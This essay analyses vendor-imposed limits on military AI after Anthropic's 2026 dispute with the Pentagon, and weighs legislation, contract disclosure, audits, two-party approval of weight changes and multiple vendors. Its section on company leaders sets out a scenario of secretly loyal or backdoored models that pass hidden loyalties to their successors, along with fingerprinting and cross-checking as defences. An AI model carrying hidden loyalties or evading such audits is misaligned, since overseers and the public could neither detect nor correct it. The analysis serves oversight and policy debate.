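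A supplier can object much earlier, because it sees the contract before the work begins. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked phone companies for their customers' call records. USA Today reported in 2006 that one of them, Qwest, had refused because no court had approved the request. But Qwest refused in secret, so its refusal did not alert Congress or the public, and the agency collected records from other companies.

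Anthropic refused publicly, and legislators responded quickly. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, 2026) announced a bill on 17 March, 18 days after President Trump's ban. The bill covered both of Anthropic's concerns, surveillance and autonomous weapons, as well as nuclear launches. The war with Iran was also drawing attention to military AI, so the response wasn't due to Anthropic alone. Still, the refusal seems to have had more effect by alerting Congress than by denying the Pentagon a model, since the Pentagon found other models within the year.

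### When the company's own leaders are the danger

Forethought lists AI company leaders, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to attempt a coup. Its main worry about the company leaders is "secret loyalty", in which a model appears to serve its users while working for someone else.

In its account, a chief executive first replaces the company's engineers with AI systems trained to follow instructions, then orders those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Eventually the military buys a descendant of these models and puts it in charge of weapons, and nobody but the executive has to know about the loyalty.

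Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears. In 2025 Forethought described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover. Building it into a leading model also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. The danger would grow if AI systems did most of a company's research, or if one company got so far ahead that outside auditors had much weaker tools than it did.

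A vendor's control over a deployed model can protect the public or threaten it. If a general ordered armed drones to surround the legislature, people would be glad that the manufacturer could switch them off. But a manufacturer that could disable an army's drones could also do so during its own coup. Forethought favours contracts that let the government and the company each veto especially dangerous projects.

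These scenarios are invented, and governments currently have far more power over AI companies than the companies have over them. For example, *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026, then lifted them 18 days later. Among the private companies discussed here, only SpaceX has had a comparable hold over a government, through Starlink in Ukraine.

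### Objections to a vendor check, and replies

#### Nobody elected the vendor

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) criticises the 79-page constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. He credits the company with publishing its principles and thinking hard about them, but argues that openness does not give it democratic authority and that, under the constitution, "Anthropic decides." He also thinks legislatures and treaties should govern the use of AI to choose bombing targets, so that it does not depend on one chief executive's moral courage.

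In 2023 Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans, chosen to represent the population, to propose principles for a model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on it showed less bias on nine social measures and performed about as well on language and reasoning. Abiri fairly complains that the constitution of 2026 never mentions this experiment. But the differences he describes between the two lists concern impartiality and accessibility, so the experiment offers little evidence about whether the public would have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

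The best reply is that declining to sell something is different from governing. Drug companies have faced a similar dispute. From about 2011, several stopped supplying American prisons with drugs for lethal injections, even in states where executions were legal, and Pfizer joined them in 2016. Some states found other ways to execute people. Texas bought drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix them to order, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. The companies made executions harder to arrange, but voters and legislatures still decided whether to have them.

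Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon with similar freedom. This reply would be much weaker if one company had the only model good enough for an essential job, because that company's terms would then work like a law that no legislature had passed.

#### The limits can change with the owners

Companies often abandon their principles when keeping them would lose money. Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, but OpenAI announced personalised advertisements in January 2026, as Abiri recounts. Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and Meta exempted the American government from its ban on military use. Anthropic now has public shareholders who might prefer a chief executive with fewer objections to military contracts.

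Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, analyse a related problem in promises between countries. A government can show that it means a promise by sacrificing something for it, but its leaders may be replaced or change their minds, especially if they gain much more power after making it. Anthropic accepted a serious risk to its revenue, which is good evidence that its leaders meant what they said in February 2026 but poor evidence of what their successors will do in 2030.

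A written contract partly solves this, because a new owner inherits it, though only until it ends or both sides amend it.

If vendors' limits are unreliable, that is also partly because government officials can punish the vendors that keep them. In a brief quoted by MeriTalk, the 17 former national security officials who supported Anthropic argued that no company can keep a commitment to safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation."

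#### A state needs control of its own forces

Wei and Shu say the military needs "decision sovereignty", which means control over which outputs may inform an action, how the system assigns tasks, which version runs, what it refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval. An officer who approves every strike can still lack this control if a supplier's rules have already removed some of the options.

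They also describe a slower kind of dependence, in which staff get used to what a model will and won't do and eventually plan their work around it. If Claude always declined a certain kind of analysis, for example, officers might stop asking for it and then forget that it was possible.

The military's need for control is a strong argument against remote shutdowns, which Anthropic had no means of carrying out. It is a weaker argument against limits that a vendor states before delivery, because the military can plan for those limits or buy a different product.

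Wei and Shu would also leave the operator in charge of the records and the rules. This would protect a country from its supplier without protecting citizens from the operator. If a defence ministry were compiling files on protest organisers, it would also hold the logs and decide what the system refused. Pentagon control does not automatically give any control to Congress or the courts, which are also part of the state.

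#### The military may get a different set of principles

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But according to Abiri, the company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". He concludes that the strictest principles apply to the public but not to the military.

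His conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The constitution says only that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it, so Claude Gov may have kept much of it. Anthropic also had good reasons to adapt the model for classified work, and it put its two main restrictions in the contract.

Outsiders cannot check how many of Anthropic's trained restrictions Claude Gov kept. The appeals court in Washington cited them as a risk to the military, while Abiri worries that the military's version lacks them. Anthropic could reduce this confusion by publishing the principles for its government models. Publishing a rule against helping to overthrow an elected legislature, for example, would not reveal military secrets.

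### Who would gain power from each reform

Most reform proposals would give someone new power over government AI, so it helps to ask who would get that power and who could stop them from using it. The last column of the table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who gains power | Who could defeat it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws banning specific uses | Congress and the courts | A president who vetoes the law, or officials who waive it or read it narrowly | Several bills introduced; some limits in a Senate committee's defence bill |
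| Disclosure of contract terms | Congressional committees or inspectors general | An agency that withholds papers, or a president who dismisses the inspector | Described; lawmakers have requested some contracts |
| Auditors with security clearances | The auditors and whoever reads their findings | The agency that grants clearances, or a company that limits access | Described; a bill outline includes outside checks on companies |
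| Two-party approval of changes to weights | The vendor and the government, each against the other | The two acting together, or a government that changes models | Described |
| Several vendors at once | The government as customer | One developer that gets far ahead | Adopted by the Pentagon |
| Models trained to refuse unlawful orders | Whoever writes the rules | Anyone who can retrain the model or disguise the order | Partly adopted by Anthropic; no federal requirement |

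#### Laws that ban particular uses

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says some military decisions are too consequential for machines, however well AI performs. The bill would also ban autonomous killing, but the defence secretary could waive that ban in writing, according to a summary on congress.wiki. The public would get an unclassified notice, but the details could go in a classified annex. So Hegseth, who demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its AI, could also have approved exceptions to the ban.

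The bill has not advanced since March, but other senators introduced similar bills in June. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI (MeriTalk). Another, the HALO Act, exempts mines, some defensive systems and cyber capabilities (The Debrief).

Congress has made the most progress through the annual defence authorization bill. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says that the text largely follows a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Slotkin told NOTUS for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that nothing controversial would have got into the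 draft so early.

The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, but people would have to be able to supervise and stop them, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. Those records could show whether a person had really made the decision, something Anthropic had no way of finding out. The draft would also require an independent testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the administration could weaken the rule without repealing it.

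The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills. Most of the proposals also cover only the Pentagon. If the FBI or an immigration agency used a model to compile files on protest organisers, a ban on Pentagon surveillance would not apply. One bill described by MeriTalk would limit some of this work by restricting the intelligence and other support the Pentagon gives to civilian agencies.

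Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October. Outside groups wanted stronger rules in the final text. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) thought the Senate's proposals left important gaps in civilian protection, as they wrote in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, and the Center for American Progress called for robust guardrails in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating additions on chip exports, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

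Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If everyone votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that this division of power will make the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain.

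#### Showing the contracts to someone outside the agency

If Congress or an inspector general could read every AI contract, a vendor would no longer be the only outsider who knew what an agency had asked for. A committee could see, for example, whether Google's reported clause on surveillance is binding, or whether the Pentagon gave OpenAI terms it had refused to give Anthropic.

From January, the new committee chairs can issue subpoenas without waiting for a statute. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how federal agencies use AI surveillance tools. Agencies often resist subpoenas, and a court fight can outlast a two-year Congress. But unlike a vendor's cleared engineers, members of Congress are protected by the Constitution from prosecution for what they say in a debate or hearing, even if they reveal secret information. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection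 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

An inspector general works inside the agency and can examine how staff use a model, which the contract alone would not show. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Disclosure to both an inspector general and a congressional committee would be safer, because the president cannot dismiss members of Congress.

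Contract terms are much more useful when people inside the agency can report what happens under them. A bill that MeriTalk describes would protect staff who report misuse of AI and give them confidential and anonymous ways to do it.

Congress could also require an agency to notify a committee whenever it rejects a vendor because of the vendor's limits on use. Legislators would then learn which lawful uses the agency did not want to rule out, even if the vendor was afraid to complain publicly.

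#### Auditors with security clearances

An auditor might check how a developer built a model or how an agency uses it. These are separate jobs, because a government can misuse a sound model.

Forethought says auditors would need access to a model's internal activity and training data to find a secret loyalty, and ideally also to the training code and a history of who changed it. A company that wouldn't give outsiders all of this could let its own staff do the fuller audit while outsiders did a more limited one. But staff would be poorly placed to investigate their own chief executive.

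Congress has begun to consider outside checks on developers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, although its sponsors have released only an outline. They want companies to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines for violations. They also propose an emergency power to stop dangerous models. An administration with a grudge against a vendor might misuse that power, so the due process the sponsors promise will be very important.

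Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Forethought thinks an executive could most easily plant a secret loyalty at that stage.

Checking the government's use would be harder, because auditors would need access to classified networks. The Pentagon decides who can access its systems, so it could exclude an auditor who asked awkward questions. Auditors appointed by Congress would be harder to exclude. The Government Accountability Office, which already does classified work for Congress, would be a natural choice.

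#### Two parties to approve each change

Forethought suggests several ways to prevent one person from secretly altering a model. One is to require more than one person's permission to use a version without its safeguards. Another is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all of a model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code. If a vendor, the Pentagon and an inspector general each kept a copy of the fingerprint, any of them with access to the model could tell whether someone had changed it.

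A fingerprint reveals changes to a model's weights but doesn't prevent them. Engineers could prevent them by encrypting the weights and requiring both the vendor and the government to approve the installation of a new version. Anthropic already needed the Pentagon's agreement to replace a Claude model. Two-party approval would also require the Pentagon to get Anthropic's agreement before retraining the model to remove its refusals.

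Whether a military could accept this would depend on the details. If both parties had to approve every use, the vendor could block an operation. If they had to approve only changes to the weights, the installed version would keep running during a dispute. The military would still need a way to fix an urgent fault, perhaps by going back to an earlier version that both sides had approved.

Shared approval would also not prevent misuse that needs no retraining. An analyst could give an unaltered model the list of protest organisers, and the fingerprint would still match. The people who operate the computers might also manage to copy the decrypted weights while the model is running. A government that disliked the arrangement could use an open model instead. Patell and Guest class escrow, in which a third party holds something for both sides, among the most speculative mechanisms in their work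 on promises between countries.

#### Several vendors at once

Forethought wants militaries to use several suppliers so that no single executive can corrupt all of a country's military AI. Wei and Shu also want several suppliers, but so that the military can replace any supplier that changes its terms. Their proposed test is whether a mission could continue after one supplier withdrew.

The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies protect it from a disloyal vendor, but they also make each vendor's refusal less effective.

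Eight contracts may also provide less independence than they seem to. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly sell cloud computing and often run other companies' models. Forethought warns that if every supplier uses the same developer's AI to design its military systems, that developer could still compromise all of those systems.

Models from different companies could check each other's work. For example, one company's model could propose targets and another's could look for errors or signs of sabotage. An executive who had corrupted the first model would also have to corrupt the second. This would help a government catch a disloyal supplier, but it would do nothing to stop a government from using both models for something illegal.

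#### Models that refuse unlawful orders

American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, and Forethought wants military AI to do the same. It also suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to put down an uprising.

People may reasonably hesitate to give a machine this kind of discretion. A model that refused every legally doubtful order would be useless in a war. But if it accepted any official explanation, it would not stop a coup, because a president planning one could have lawyers or another AI system write a convincing justification for each order.

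Whoever wrote the rules for the models would hold the power. At present that is usually the developer, so the objection that nobody elected the developer also applies here. Congress could write the rules instead, and the military could test whether the models followed them. This would also protect developers, because it would be hard to call a company a security risk for building in a refusal that the law required.

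A model may lack the facts it needs to apply even good rules. Suppose a president sends armed drones to a state capital and a judge forbids it an hour later. A model on a network cut off from the internet would have no record of the ruling unless someone entered it. Forethought also suggests requiring several senior officers to approve orders for any large group of autonomous weapons. Officers can read the news and call a lawyer, and some might refuse.
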